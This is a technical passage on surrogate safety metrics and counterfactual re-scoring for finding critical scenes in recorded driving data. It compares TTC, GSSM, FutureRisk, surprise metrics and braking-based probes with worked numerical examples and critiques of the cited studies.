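To measure how much the flagged scenes depend on the thresholds or weights, a practitioner can change these settings by, say, 20% and compare the flagged sets from before and after. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of scenes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the index is low, the selection depends more on the settings than on the traffic.

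### Harmless scenes on the list

The opposite error is to flag traffic that was never close to harm. Li and colleagues, in *Simulating the Unseen*, note that many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and they find no consensus on what values between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds indicate about collision risk. Braking is one cause of this error. Lu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Tak, which found that TTC clearly overestimates risk while a car is decelerating.

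Metrics can also overestimate danger because they make pessimistic assumptions. In one VICE incident that Singh and colleagues examined, a metric that assumes the worst behavior from the leader predicted a collision much sooner than TTC did. It allowed for the leader braking at 6 m/s², but the leader never braked at even 1 m/s². Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a rule for the minimum safe distance between vehicles, greatly overestimated the number of unsafe moments in highD when Singh and colleagues set its response time to 1.9 seconds. A test based on a United Nations regulation overestimated the number even more because it counted every moment above 60 km/h behind another vehicle as unsafe.

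Close but controlled following is the hardest case to score. The metrics that can detect danger at equal speeds assume that the leader stops suddenly, so they flag every driver who keeps a short gap, including the many whose leader never brakes. Lu and colleagues call fast driving at nearly equal speeds "always unsafe in reality", but someone looking for scenes in which a planner has to act might call the same traffic uneventful. Which description fits depends on how likely the leader was to brake, and that can't be determined from the recording.

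A flagged scene may be a false alarm if nobody brakes or steers before, during or after the supposed danger. A few such scenes are expected, but if they fill the top of the list, the score is mostly measuring traffic density or drivers' following habits.

### Do metric counts track crashes?

If a metric measures real danger, places with many bad scores should also have many crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) tested this for hard-braking events, in which a vehicle's deceleration exceeds a set limit. The study matched events from navigation sessions on Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Segments with hard-braking events outnumbered segments with crashes by a factor of 18, which is the main attraction of the measure.

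Segments with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile, after adjustment for road type, lanes, ramps and curvature. The link was much stronger in Virginia, with a coefficient of 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, doubling a segment's hard-braking rate is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but California's is too small to be of much use on its own.

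Hard-braking rates can still be informative at the extremes. One short stretch of freeway near San Francisco Bay, where fast traffic merges and exits within about 100 meters, had more than 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate over 70 times the California freeway average. But the braking data came from September 2025 and the crashes from the previous decade, so the comparison can only reflect lasting features of a road, such as its layout.

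This supports a modest defense of surrogate metrics. Similarly, *Simulating the Unseen* concludes from earlier literature that the metrics can rank relative severity but cannot give absolute risk, because the correlation between metric counts and crash counts varies with context, threshold and study design. A ranking is enough for a road agency deciding which junction to rebuild. Thousands of vehicles pass each segment, so the average can be right even if most individual events would not have led to a crash.

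This defense is weaker for scenario mining, which ranks single scenes and so has no such average to rely on. The argument holds best for scenes of the same kind, such as two near misses behind a braking car, but not for comparing a near miss with a hazard that someone handled before it became one. Even for roads, averaging may not remove the bias toward underrating hazards that drivers handle early. Where drivers can see a hazard from far away, they may slow gently and produce few hard-braking events, though an inattentive driver would still crash there.

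### Are better metrics enough?

Researchers in the metric tradition can reply that these are faults of old formulas. The most developed alternative is the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM) of Jiao and colleagues, which learns what normal spacing looks like and scores how far an encounter departs from it. A neural network takes the context *X*, such as the speeds and directions of both road users and optionally the weather and recent motion, and estimates the distribution of spacing *S* that people keep in that context. For an observed spacing *s*, the score is

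GSSM = log₁₀[ln 0.5 ÷ ln Pr(S > s | X)].

The quantity in brackets is the number of similar encounters among which the spacing *s* would have an even chance of being the smallest. A median spacing scores 0. If only 1% of drivers in the same context come closer, the number is 69 and the score is 1.8. In one analysis, Jiao and colleagues set the threshold at 2.52, or about 331 encounters, which corresponds to a spacing that only about one driver in 480 would go below.

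The method of Jiao and colleagues requires no crash data for training. They trained it on various combinations of ordinary US driving, US intersections and German highway lane changes, with about 522,000 samples from each. They tested it on trajectories reconstructed from a US study that recorded more than 3,300 vehicles between 2010 and 2013. The test data included 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes, each with a dangerous period, and 3,777 safe periods for comparison.

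A version trained only on the German lane changes did best overall. With a threshold that caught 90% of the dangerous periods, its precision was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for two-dimensional TTC and 0.80 for anticipated collision time. Anticipated collision time is the shortest distance between two road users divided by the rate at which that distance shrinks. The version's median warning came 2.6 seconds before impact or closest approach, slightly later than the 2.8 seconds for the other two metrics. The gains were larger in conflicts other than rear-end ones. For crossing and turning, a version with more context scored 0.60 on a measure of accuracy at high detection rates, compared with 0.37 for the best older metric.

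There are two reasons to be cautious about this test. First, the recordings did not identify which road user was dangerous, so it was chosen by a vote among the metrics, in which GSSM versions outnumbered the four older metrics. Second, dangerous periods were unusually common, at about 40% of the total. The reported precision implies that GSSM flagged roughly 14% of the safe periods, compared with 30% for two-dimensional TTC. In an archive where one period in a thousand is dangerous, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct at a 14% false-alarm rate.

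GSSM also transferred poorly to one set of simulated crashes. Luo and colleagues applied the released version without retraining and measured how often a trajectory with a collision scored higher than one without. GSSM reached 0.567, where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.685 for the best version of TTC and 0.793 for FutureRisk, their own learned score. On a second set of simulated driving, GSSM did much better, reaching 0.817 compared with 0.827 for FutureRisk.

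FutureRisk first estimates the time a driver needs by adding a reaction time, the closing speed divided by the available braking, and a margin for uncertainty. A network can adjust the typical value to the context, but only to between half and twice this physical estimate. A second part of the network estimates when a critical event, meaning a collision or unusually hard evasive action, would occur. The score combines the time needed with the predicted time of the event, but a searcher still has to decide which score is high enough to flag.

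Surprise-based metrics compare a road user's motion with a forecast of it. The master's thesis *Comparing Waymo’s ‘Surprise’-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics* (Mao, 2026) tested them on highway cut-ins in the highD dataset, using constant-velocity forecasts. Surprise and a headway-based search together flagged 1,225 events. Both flagged 941 of these, a Jaccard index of 0.77, and surprise alone flagged only nine. Against manual labels, headway had an average precision of 0.98, and the best surprise metric had 0.95. But the labeling treated a headway below 3 seconds as critical, which favors headway. Mao concludes that surprise can complement headway but does not measure urgency.

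| Metric | Close following at equal speed | Turning, crossing and merging | Early, mild action |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC with disturbance, PICUD | Yes, by assuming that the leader brakes | No | No |
| Two-dimensional TTC | No | Partly | No |
| GSSM | Yes, if the spacing is unusual for the context | Better than older metrics | No |
| FutureRisk | No separate test | Yes, in simulation | No |
| Surprise metrics | No, since steady following is predictable | Tested only on highway cut-ins | Only if another road user did something unexpected |

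None of these metrics fully fixes the first failure, because they all score the motion that took place. GSSM may even reinforce it, because it learns from ordinary driving, where people routinely slow down early, so a driver who does this looks normal. Surprise comes closest to fixing it, because a sudden cut-in is still surprising even if the driver behind handles it smoothly. But when the hazard is a stationary queue, there is no surprising motion to detect.

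A metric that was better at detecting danger when drivers react mildly would not score higher on these tests. The US study behind the GSSM test defines a near-crash by a rapid evasive maneuver and counts milder reactions in normal driving as safe, so flagging a driver who reacted mildly would count as a false alarm. Lu and colleagues excluded events in which the braking record showed no clear reaction.

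One remedy that keeps TTC as the metric is to measure it when the driver first reacts, before the reaction can change it. In the queue example, this gives 3.2 seconds for the driver who reacts latest, 5.7 seconds for case A and 10.7 seconds for the driver who reacts earliest. Even the 4.5-second threshold that Lu and colleagues needed would miss case A and the earliest driver. A threshold of 11 seconds would catch all three, but it would also flag almost every other driver who approaches a queue.

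## Re-scoring a scenario with one trajectory replaced

Counterfactual re-scoring replaces what one road user did after a chosen moment with a different behavior, called the probe, and scores the scenario again with the same metrics. It is an alternative to raising the threshold. Stoler and colleagues built SafeShift around this idea, and Navarro and colleagues later added it to their toolkit as an option.

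### The procedure

A program that already scores recorded scenarios needs these further steps:

1. Score the pairs of road users as recorded and store each pair's score.
2. Choose a cut time, after which one road user's recorded behavior will no longer count.
3. Choose the road user to alter, skipping anyone without a valid measurement at the cut.
4. Keep that road user's recorded positions up to the cut and build a new path from the next instant to the end of the recording. Derive speed and heading from the new path, since most metrics need them.
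5. Leave everyone else on their recorded paths.
6. Recompute the metrics for every pair that includes the altered road user, using only instants when the other one has a valid position. The remaining pairs have not changed.
7. Subtract each pair's stored score from its new one. Keep the result if the difference exceeds a threshold, and discard it otherwise.
8. Restore the recorded path and go back to step 3 for the next road user.
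9. Give the scenario the largest difference that survived, and rank all scenarios by this number.

The toolkit follows this outline. SafeShift gives each road user the higher of two scores, one for the recorded path and one for the altered path, and then combines these into a scene score in the usual way. It has no threshold and doesn't rank by differences.

The toolkit is probably the easier starting point for anyone who wants working code. The repository that Stoler and colleagues released includes ready-made lists of scenes, but its scoring instructions are still marked "to be provided later".

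### When to cut

Both systems replace the trajectory from the point where the dataset separates history from future, which leaves eight seconds to replace in Waymo's data and six in Argoverse. This split suits prediction research, where a program may use only the history, but it is unrelated to when a driver reacted.

Re-scoring removes only the reactions that come after the cut. The three drivers from the earlier example approach a queue at 15 m/s and start to brake 47.5, 85 and 160 meters away from it. If the cut falls when each is 110 meters away, the first two are still traveling at 15 m/s and would reach the queue in 7.3 seconds. The third has already slowed to 12.2 m/s and would need 9.0 seconds, longer than the eight seconds that remain. Re-scoring with a fixed cut therefore weakens the bias against drivers who react early but doesn't remove it.

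A searcher can also place the cut at an event in the recording. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of what might have happened if a trained operator had not taken over from the driving system. They use the actual behavior of the vehicle and everyone around it up to the takeover, then simulate the vehicle's response for a few seconds. Recordings of ordinary human driving have no takeovers, so a searcher could instead cut at the first instant of braking, or repeat the procedure with a cut at every second, which multiplies the computation by the number of cuts.

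### Continuing along the lane

SafeShift's probe has a road user "maintain its current progress within a lane". Stoler and colleagues interpret this as a distracted driver who ignores everything outside the car. But this driver still steers around bends, so a closer match might be someone who has switched on cruise control and lane keeping and stopped watching the road. The driver also stays inattentive for a long time, eight seconds, until the recording ends.

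The continuation has to follow the lane because a straight line would produce false collisions on bends. If a car traveling at 10 m/s around a curve with a 50-meter radius went straight instead, it would be 3.9 meters from the center of its lane after two seconds, which is usually far enough to put it in the next lane, possibly facing oncoming traffic.

The first task is to work out which lane the road user is in. SafeShift uses a method from Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *MEAT*, which gives each nearby lane segment a confidence at every instant:

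confidence = max(0, 1 − distance to the segment's centerline ÷ 5 m).

The method keeps segments with a confidence above 0.5, those whose centerline is less than 2.5 meters away. If lanes are 3.5 meters wide, a car in the middle of a lane matches only that lane, while a car halfway between two lanes matches both with a confidence of 0.65 each. The method then searches the map for sequences of matching segments that a vehicle could have driven by continuing from one segment into the next or by changing lanes. It picks the sequence with the highest average confidence.

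Schmidt and colleagues apply this to the whole track to label maneuvers such as left turns. For the probe, Stoler and colleagues use the lane sequence from the history alone, so the continuation doesn't depend on where the driver later went. They also connect lanes that meet at a physically plausible angle, even where the map doesn't. If the lane forks after the cut, the programmer has to choose a branch or treat each branch as a separate probe.

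The second task is to convert the position into lane-based, or Frenet, coordinates, which are the distance *s* along the centerline and the sideways offset *d* from it. Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023) describe the conversion in detail in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*. When there are several centerlines, as at an intersection, they choose the one that best matches the recorded path in both closeness and shape.

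A stored centerline is a list of points p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, with straight segments between them. To convert a position *x*, the program finds the nearest point on the line. On the segment from pⱼ to pⱼ₊₁, the fraction of the way along is

u = (x − pⱼ) · (pⱼ₊₁ − pⱼ) ÷ |pⱼ₊₁ − pⱼ|²,

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The nearest point on the segment is q = pⱼ + u(pⱼ₊₁ − pⱼ), and the program uses the segment whose *q* is closest to *x*. Then *s* is the total length of the earlier segments plus the distance from pⱼ to *q*, and *d* is the distance from *x* to *q*, positive on one side of the line and negative on the other. Ye and colleagues write the same projection with the slope of each segment, which fails when a segment runs exactly parallel to the map's vertical axis.

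Positions in a wedge on the outer side of each kink in the line project onto neither segment. Ye and colleagues assign these positions to the kink, and limiting *u* to between 0 and 1 has the same effect. Several positions can then share the same coordinates, but the resulting error averaged less than a tenth of a millimeter.

The continuation itself is simple. If the road user has speed *v* along the lane at the cut time t₀, then

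s(t) = s₀ + v(t − t₀) and d(t) = d₀.

To convert back, the program moves a distance *s* along the centerline and then *d* to the side.

The second equation holds the sideways offset fixed, which is close to the idea of making steady progress within a lane. Constant velocity in these coordinates could also mean keeping the sideways velocity, but then a drift of 0.3 m/s at the cut would carry a car 2.4 meters sideways in eight seconds. Similarly, an error of 0.5 m/s in the forward speed at the cut becomes a position error of 4 meters by the end, so averaging the speed over a few instants is safer than trusting one measurement.

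Road users without a lane continue in a straight line at constant velocity in ordinary map coordinates. Many of them are pedestrians and cyclists, whose replaced trajectories can't be interpreted as those of a distracted driver. A pedestrian who stopped at the curb in the original scenario instead walks into the road, covering about 11 meters in eight seconds at a normal pace. Navarro and colleagues specify that their toolkit's probe uses constant velocity but don't say whether it uses lane coordinates, so users should check how it handles bends before trusting the contacts it finds there.

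### Altering one road user or both

With two road users and two possible paths for each, there are several ways to combine the scores. Stoler and colleagues define five.

| Variant | Score for a road user |
|---|---|
| Recorded | Everyone follows their recorded path |
| Extrapolated | Everyone continues at constant speed |
| Asymmetric | This road user continues at constant speed, and everyone else follows their recorded path |
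| Combined | The higher of the recorded and extrapolated scores |
| Asymmetric combined | The higher of the recorded and asymmetric scores |

The extrapolated variant is close to the 1977 Oslo definition of a traffic conflict, which assumes that both road users' movements remain unchanged. *TCT Manual 2018* (2018) credits this definition to Amundsen and Hydén. The extrapolated variant is also the only one of the five that a program can compute at the cut, without knowing the future, but it can miss the danger that re-scoring is meant to find.

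Suppose two cars are traveling at 15 m/s, 30 meters apart. Just after the cut, the leader brakes at 3 m/s² for a red light and the follower brakes too. If both instead continue at constant speed, the gap stays at 30 meters, TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero. If only the follower continues at constant speed, it hits the braking leader after 4.5 seconds. If only the leader does, it pulls away from the follower. The follower therefore gets a high asymmetric score and the leader a low one, which is correct because the follower's braking prevented the crash. The recorded and extrapolated variants can't distinguish the drivers this way, because both drivers get their pair score from the same pair of paths.

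The asymmetric variant can also underrate a conflict. Suppose two cars are each 50 meters from a crossing and traveling at 10 m/s, so both would arrive after 5 seconds. One brakes to a stop at the edge of the crossing, and the other accelerates at 2 m/s² to get through first. If the first car had not braked, the second would still have cleared the crossing about 0.9 seconds before the first arrived, assuming the second has to travel 8.5 meters through the crossing to get clear. If the second car had not accelerated, the first would still have stopped. Only altering both trajectories produces a collision, because either driver's action was enough to prevent it. The 0.9-second margin would still raise the asymmetric score, but not enough to reflect the severity of the conflict.

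Altering one road user at a time tests whether that person's later behavior was necessary to avoid a collision, given what everyone else did. Altering both tests whether the two were on course for a collision at the cut. For mining scenarios, the first test has the advantage of leaving most of the scene as recorded. It is also closer to what developers usually want to know, which is what would happen if one driver or system failed while the rest of the traffic behaved normally.

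Taking the higher of the recorded and constant-speed scores keeps scenes that would be safer at constant speed. For example, a driver who accelerates into a narrow gap is in more danger than they would be at constant speed, so the scene keeps its recorded score. Stoler and colleagues adopted the asymmetric combined variant after comparing all five variants.

Its main weakness is that the comparison uses the road user's total score, which includes individual features such as acceleration. These features mostly fall at constant speed. For example, a driver might have a recorded individual score of 8 because of hard acceleration, and pair scores that add up to 1. At constant speed, the individual score drops to 4 and the pair scores rise to a total of 4. The total score falls from 9 to 8, so the program keeps the recorded score and the result leaves out the new danger.

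The scene score is also odd to interpret because it adds up the scores of all road users, and each score may come from a version of the scene in which only that road user's trajectory was replaced. A high total can therefore combine many counterfactuals that could never happen together, such as thirty scenarios that each have a different driver as the only distracted one.

### Sweeping the probe over a scene

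Navarro and colleagues call one component of the toolkit a prober. It searches for a single change that makes the scenario more dangerous. It first alters the ego vehicle and recomputes the scores for its pairs with all other road users. Then it restores the ego vehicle and alters each of the other road users in turn, recomputing only the score for that road user's pair with the ego vehicle. It keeps the change that raises a score the most, or returns an empty result if no rise exceeds the threshold.

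The output records which road user was altered, the replacement path, the time index of the criticality, and the scores before and after for the scene and for each affected pair. It also notes whether the altered road user was the ego vehicle. If so, the scene shows what could happen when the automated vehicle fails to react. Otherwise, it shows another road user failing to react near the automated vehicle, which still follows its recorded path despite the change.

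Navarro and colleagues use only interaction scores in this comparison. Changing one road user's path alters how that road user interacts with others but not how the others behave individually, so the interaction score isolates the effect of the change. This also avoids the problem with the hard-accelerating driver, whose pair score would otherwise rise from 1 to 4 and count as a difference of 3.

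Measuring the difference for each pair also avoids diluting it in the scene average. In a scene with 50 road users, a rise of 5 in one pair's score, counted once for each of the two road users, raises the average by only 0.2. The threshold is configurable but, like the scores, may not transfer between datasets.

The prober skips pairs that don't include the ego vehicle to reduce computation. In a scene with 30 road users, including the ego vehicle, this leaves 29 of the 435 possible pairs.

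| | Pairs with the ego vehicle | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 29 | 435 |
| Replacement paths to build | 30 | 30 |
| Pair scores to recompute | 58 | 870 |

Each pair needs two new scores, one with each member's trajectory replaced. For *n* road users, this makes 2(n − 1) scores for the ego vehicle's pairs and n(n − 1) for all pairs. Covering all pairs therefore takes n/2 times as many scores, or 15 times as many for the 30 road users here. A program that rescored the whole scene after every change would compute 30 × 435 = 13,050 pair scores, of which 12,180 would be unchanged.

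Choosing the road user before altering anything would include the other pairs with less computation. *CounterScene* uses the geometry of the conflict and a danger score to pick the road user whose behavior maintains safety. The result then depends on picking the right one, whereas a sweep tries every road user.

### The two queue cases at constant speed

In cases A and B, a car stopped short of a stationary queue without crossing the common thresholds for TTC or DRAC. The table shows the results of replacing the car's trajectory, from the moment it starts braking, with one in which it keeps its speed. The scores use TTC, DRAC and headway, with Glasmacher and colleagues' weights and their cap of 2 on each contribution.

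| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| **Time until contact** | **5.67 s** | **4.57 s** |
| Speed at contact | 15 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Score as recorded | 1.09 | 1.71 |
| Score at constant speed | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Difference | 4.91 | 4.29 |
| Constant braking that would just avoid contact | 1.32 m/s² | 2.74 m/s² |
| Longest delay before braking at 6 m/s² | 4.4 s | 2.5 s |

Both cases now end in a collision, so any reasonable threshold flags the danger that the drivers removed. But the re-scored result doesn't distinguish case A, which was easy to handle, from the more demanding case B. In case A, the driver could have looked away for more than four seconds and still stopped by braking at 6 m/s².

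Ranking by the difference puts the two cases in the wrong order. Every contribution reaches its cap when the cars touch, so both scenes get the same score at constant speed, and the one with the lower recorded score rises more. The near miss from the earlier example, with a recorded score of about 3.7, would rise by only 2.3 and rank below both. Anyone who ranks by difference should therefore keep a separate list of scenes with high recorded scores, or the search will favor the scenes that drivers handled best.

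Removing the caps makes matters worse, because the ranking then depends mostly on how the measurements happen to line up with the moment of contact. With ten measurements a second, the last one before contact in case A comes when the car is 1 meter from the queue, which gives an uncapped score of 67.5. If the car had started 0.9 meters closer, the last measurement would come at 0.1 meters and the score would be 675. It is better to record that contact occurred and to sort contacts by another measure, such as impact speed or the braking that would have prevented them.

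A program also has to stop scoring at the first contact. The replacement path doesn't model the physics of a collision, so the car keeps driving through the queue. In eight seconds, it gets 35 meters past the first contact in case A and 86 meters in case B. If each queued car takes up 6.5 meters of road, it has 6 collisions in case A and up to 14 in case B. A score that sums over pairs, as SafeShift's does, would depend on the length of the queue.

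Both cases can still be identified as critical in a shorter recording. If only five seconds remained after the cut, case B would still end in contact. Case A would not, but its TTC would have fallen to 0.67 seconds by then, so a threshold of 1.5 seconds would flag it.

A wide range of cut times would flag case A. The car would reach the queue within eight seconds if the cut fell anywhere from 2.3 seconds before braking starts to 9.1 seconds after, by which time the car has almost stopped. Nearly every driver who stops behind a queue or a line at a red light produces the same result. Navarro and colleagues expect an ego vehicle that doesn't react to matter mostly in places like these, where another vehicle is close enough to hit. Their sweep over all road users found a critical change in more than half of the scenarios from each dataset.

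Assuming constant speed can also make a vehicle that was speeding up block the car behind it. Suppose the ego vehicle is moving at 2 m/s as traffic starts off at a green light, with another car 8 meters behind at the same speed. If the ego vehicle stays at 2 m/s while the car behind follows its recorded acceleration of 1.5 m/s², they collide after 3.3 seconds, though in reality the driver behind would wait.

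For a stationary queue, re-scoring adds little to TTC at the cut. The time until contact equals that TTC, so flagging every contact within eight seconds is the same as flagging every TTC below eight seconds. Re-scoring adds more when the other road user's later movement creates the danger, as with the leader who brakes for a red light. In that example, TTC at the cut is infinite, so no threshold would catch it, but the altered follower hits the leader after 4.5 seconds.

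## Choosing which what-if to ask

Holding one road user at constant speed is only one possible probe. Anyone designing a probe has to choose whose behavior to alter, what that road user does instead, and how severe the change is.

| Probe | Who is altered | What they do instead | What sets the severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | Any one road user | Carries on without reacting | Time left in the recording |
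| Late reaction | A driver who braked | Brakes later | Length of the delay |
| Braking leader | The vehicle ahead | Brakes hard without warning | Its braking rate and the follower's reaction time |
| Misbehaving drivers | Everyone except the ego vehicle | Look away, run a red light, overlook the ego vehicle | An adjustable intensity |
| Removed yielding | The road user who keeps the scene safe | Doesn't give way | How much of the safety margin disappears |

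Altering the ego vehicle tests its own reactions, while altering somebody else tests how much room it had left for other people's mistakes.

The severity of the change largely determines how many scenes a probe flags. A delay of a tenth of a second would flag almost nothing, while eight seconds of constant speed flags nearly every traffic queue. Short changes are also more plausible. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) considers it reasonable to keep everyone else on their recorded paths for about a second after the change, because drivers take roughly that long to react.

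### A driver who reacts late

A milder alternative to constant speed is to let the driver brake, but later. Suppose the drivers in cases A and B, who both stopped 10 meters short of a stationary queue, had started braking 2.5 seconds later. If a car has speed *v* and gap *G* when the recorded braking starts, a delay of δ seconds uses up vδ meters. The constant braking that would then just avoid contact is

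v² ÷ (2(G − vδ)).

| Delay | Braking needed in case A | Braking needed in case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 m/s² | 2.74 m/s² |
| 1 s | 1.61 m/s² | 3.50 m/s² |
| **2.5 s** | **2.37 m/s²** | **6.05 m/s²** |
| 4 s | 4.50 m/s² | 22.1 m/s² |

The two cases scored the same under constant speed, but a delay of 2.5 seconds separates them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) divides the braking needed behind a leader into bands. Risk is low up to 1.91 m/s², medium up to 4.03 m/s² and high up to 7.06 m/s², and harder braking is infeasible. The delay moves case A from low to medium and case B from medium to high.

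DRAC at the start of braking also puts these two cases in the right order, but it doesn't account for how quickly the situation gets worse. Suppose a third car is traveling at 10 m/s when its driver starts to brake 30 meters from the queue. It needs to decelerate at only 1.67 m/s², less than in case B. If the driver had braked 2.5 seconds later, the car would have had 5 meters left and needed 10 m/s², which is far more than in case B and beyond what most cars can do.

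The result also depends on what the driver does after the delay. One option is to replay the recorded braking 2.5 seconds late. The car would then stop 37.5 meters further on in case A and 62.5 meters in case B, so both cars hit the queue, at 9.1 and 17.7 m/s. With a 10-meter margin, this option produces a collision for every driver who was going faster than 4 m/s, so it flags almost as many scenes as constant speed does. If the late driver instead brakes at 7.06 m/s², both cars stop in time, with 32 and 7 meters to spare. Computing the braking needed avoids choosing between these assumptions.

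The 2.5-second reaction time comes from road design. According to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) guide *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, it exceeds the reaction time of 90% of drivers, and normal values are about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Stopping Sight Distance* combines it with braking at 3.4 m/s², a rate that about 90% of drivers exceed. A driver with these values would stop in time in case A but hit the queue at 16.5 m/s in case B. On snow, where FHWA gives the available braking as 0.22 g (about 2.2 m/s²), the late driver would crash in case A as well.

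However, engineers count the 2.5 seconds from when a driver sees the hazard, whereas the probe starts them when the recorded driver braked, after that driver's reaction time had already passed. The probe therefore represents someone who looked away for 2.5 seconds, not someone with slow reflexes.

Starting from the recorded braking also preserves some of the bias against early reactions. Of the three drivers who approached a queue at 15 m/s, the one who braked 47.5 meters away would need to brake at 11.25 m/s² after the delay, while the one who braked 160 meters away would need only 0.92 m/s², although the hazard was the same.

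A driver model that reacts to the hazard itself avoids this problem. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested two such models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. They found when the driver first slowed at 0.2 m/s², held the car's speed constant from that moment, and used each model to determine when the car braked. The other car kept to its recorded path.

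Both models come from a United Nations regulation, where they represent a "competent and careful" driver. In one, the simulated driver starts to perceive a cut-in when the other car moves more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and brakes only if TTC is below 2 seconds. This driver brakes hard, at 7.6 m/s², but crashed in three of the 38 events, all of which the human drivers had survived. The other model generally braked well before the humans did. Two models with the same official purpose can therefore classify different scenes as dangerous, so anyone who uses one as a probe should report which one they used.

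### A leader who brakes

Delaying a follower's reaction has no effect if there is nothing to react to. A driver who follows closely at the leader's speed can look away for several seconds without harm as long as the leader holds that speed. The probe has to change the leader's motion to reveal the danger in such a scene.

*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) proposes a measure that does this and also accounts for any acceleration by the follower. Let *g* be the gap, *u* the leader's speed, *w* the follower's speed, and α the follower's measured acceleration, with negative values set to zero. The projection also assumes a braking rate *B* for the leader, and a reaction time *T* and braking rate *b* for the follower.

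1. The leader brakes at once and stops after u²/(2B) meters.
2. The follower keeps accelerating during the reaction time. It covers wT + ½αT² meters and reaches a speed of w + αT.
3. The follower then brakes to a stop, which takes another (w + αT)²/(2b) meters.

Once both cars have stopped, the gap is

final gap = g + u²/(2B) − wT − ½αT² − (w + αT)²/(2b).

The cars can also be closest before they stop, for example when the follower brakes harder than the leader and stops first. The measure therefore uses the smallest gap at any time in the projection. While both cars' accelerations are constant, the gap is a quadratic function of time, so a program only has to check the gap when either acceleration changes and at any turning points in between. The risk score is 1 minus the ratio of the smallest gap to the starting gap. It is meant to run from 0 to 1, so a program has to cap it at 1 when the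 smallest gap is negative.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s, 22 meters apart. The leader brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower brakes at the same rate after a one-second reaction time.

| | Follower holds its speed | Follower accelerates at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | Infinite | Infinite |
| Modified TTC | Infinite | 6.6 s |
| Leader's stopping distance | 33.3 m | 33.3 m |
| Follower's stopping distance, including reaction | 53.3 m | 57.25 m |
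| **Final gap** | **+2 m** | **−1.9 m** |
| Speed at contact | No contact | 4.8 m/s |

Mild acceleration by the follower reduces the final gap by 3.9 meters and turns a near miss into a collision. Only half a meter of this is extra distance covered during the reaction time. The other 3.4 meters come from braking from 21 m/s instead of 20, so the effect grows with speed. The result is also sensitive to measurement error, because an error of 0.13 m/s² in the acceleration changes the final gap by about half a meter.

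If the follower isn't accelerating and both cars brake equally hard, the measure's final gap is the same as PICUD in the version that *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) uses, with braking at 3.3 m/s² and a reaction time of one second. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety goes further by assuming that the follower accelerates during the response time, as *Vision Zero* (2019) explains. The rule's formula for the minimum distance, given in *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022), is the same projection with worst-case values. If the follower is assumed to accelerate at 3 m/s² and then brake at 4 m/s² while the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the rule would require 62.6 meters at 20 m/s. It would flag both followers in the example, while Laughter's measure distinguishes them by what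 each was actually doing.

Laughter tested the measure on aerial recordings of one expressway section in Nanjing, China, where traffic merges and changes lanes. The data contains 745,540 frames in which one vehicle follows another. At 24 frames a second, that is only about 8.6 hours of following, by at most 1,041 vehicles.

In 51.2% of the frames, the follower was no faster than the leader, so TTC was infinite. With the values from the example, the new measure gave a risk above zero in 98.8% of these frames, and 7.6% of them ended in a projected contact. Of all frames that counted as safe under TTC, 14.4% ended in a projected contact with a TTC threshold of 1.25 seconds, 14.3% with 1.5 seconds and 13.6% with 4 seconds. The median closing speed over all projected contacts was 5.4 m/s.

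The 98.8% is less impressive than it looks. When both cars have the same speed and brake equally hard, and the follower isn't accelerating, the risk score is the reaction time divided by the headway, so it is above zero for any follower at a finite distance. The median score in the frames without a finite TTC was 0.485, which under these conditions corresponds to an ordinary headway of about two seconds. Laughter compared the measure with TTC, DRAC and modified TTC, but not with headway or PICUD, which already detect close following at equal speed.

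The new acceleration term accounts for only a minority of the contacts. In the three lanes with the highest contact rates, 18.9 to 23.1% of frames ended in contact, but only 3.4 to 5.1% did so because the follower was accelerating. If the follower had held its speed, between a sixth and just over a quarter of the contacts would not have happened, depending on the lane.

The results also depend heavily on the three assumed values. Laughter tried three settings for each, making 27 combinations. The share of TTC-safe frames that ended in contact ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%, with a median near 15%.

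| Assumption varied | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's braking: 4, 6 or 8 m/s² | 10.3% | 22.4% | 30.3% |
| Reaction time: 0.5, 1 or 1.5 s | 6.1% | 18.2% | 38.7% |
| Follower's braking: 4, 6 or 8 m/s² | 34.5% | 17.7% | 10.9% |

Each percentage is an average over the nine combinations that share that value. All the settings are defensible, so the share of contacts reflects the assumptions more than the road. A ranking of scenes may be more stable, but Laughter found that even the ranking of lanes by average risk changed considerably between settings.

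To show that the new measure adds something to modified TTC, Laughter compared the tenth of frames that each ranked as most dangerous. The Jaccard index of the two lists is 0.19 in the paper's abstract and 0.21 in its text. Laughter concludes that roughly four-fifths of the new measure's most dangerous frames are absent from the other list, but this misreads the index. For two lists of equal length with a Jaccard index of *J*, the share of each list that also appears in the other is 2*J*/(1 + *J*), which is 32% for 0.19 and 35% for 0.21. About two-thirds of each list is therefore absent from the other, so the two measures are still far from interchangeable.

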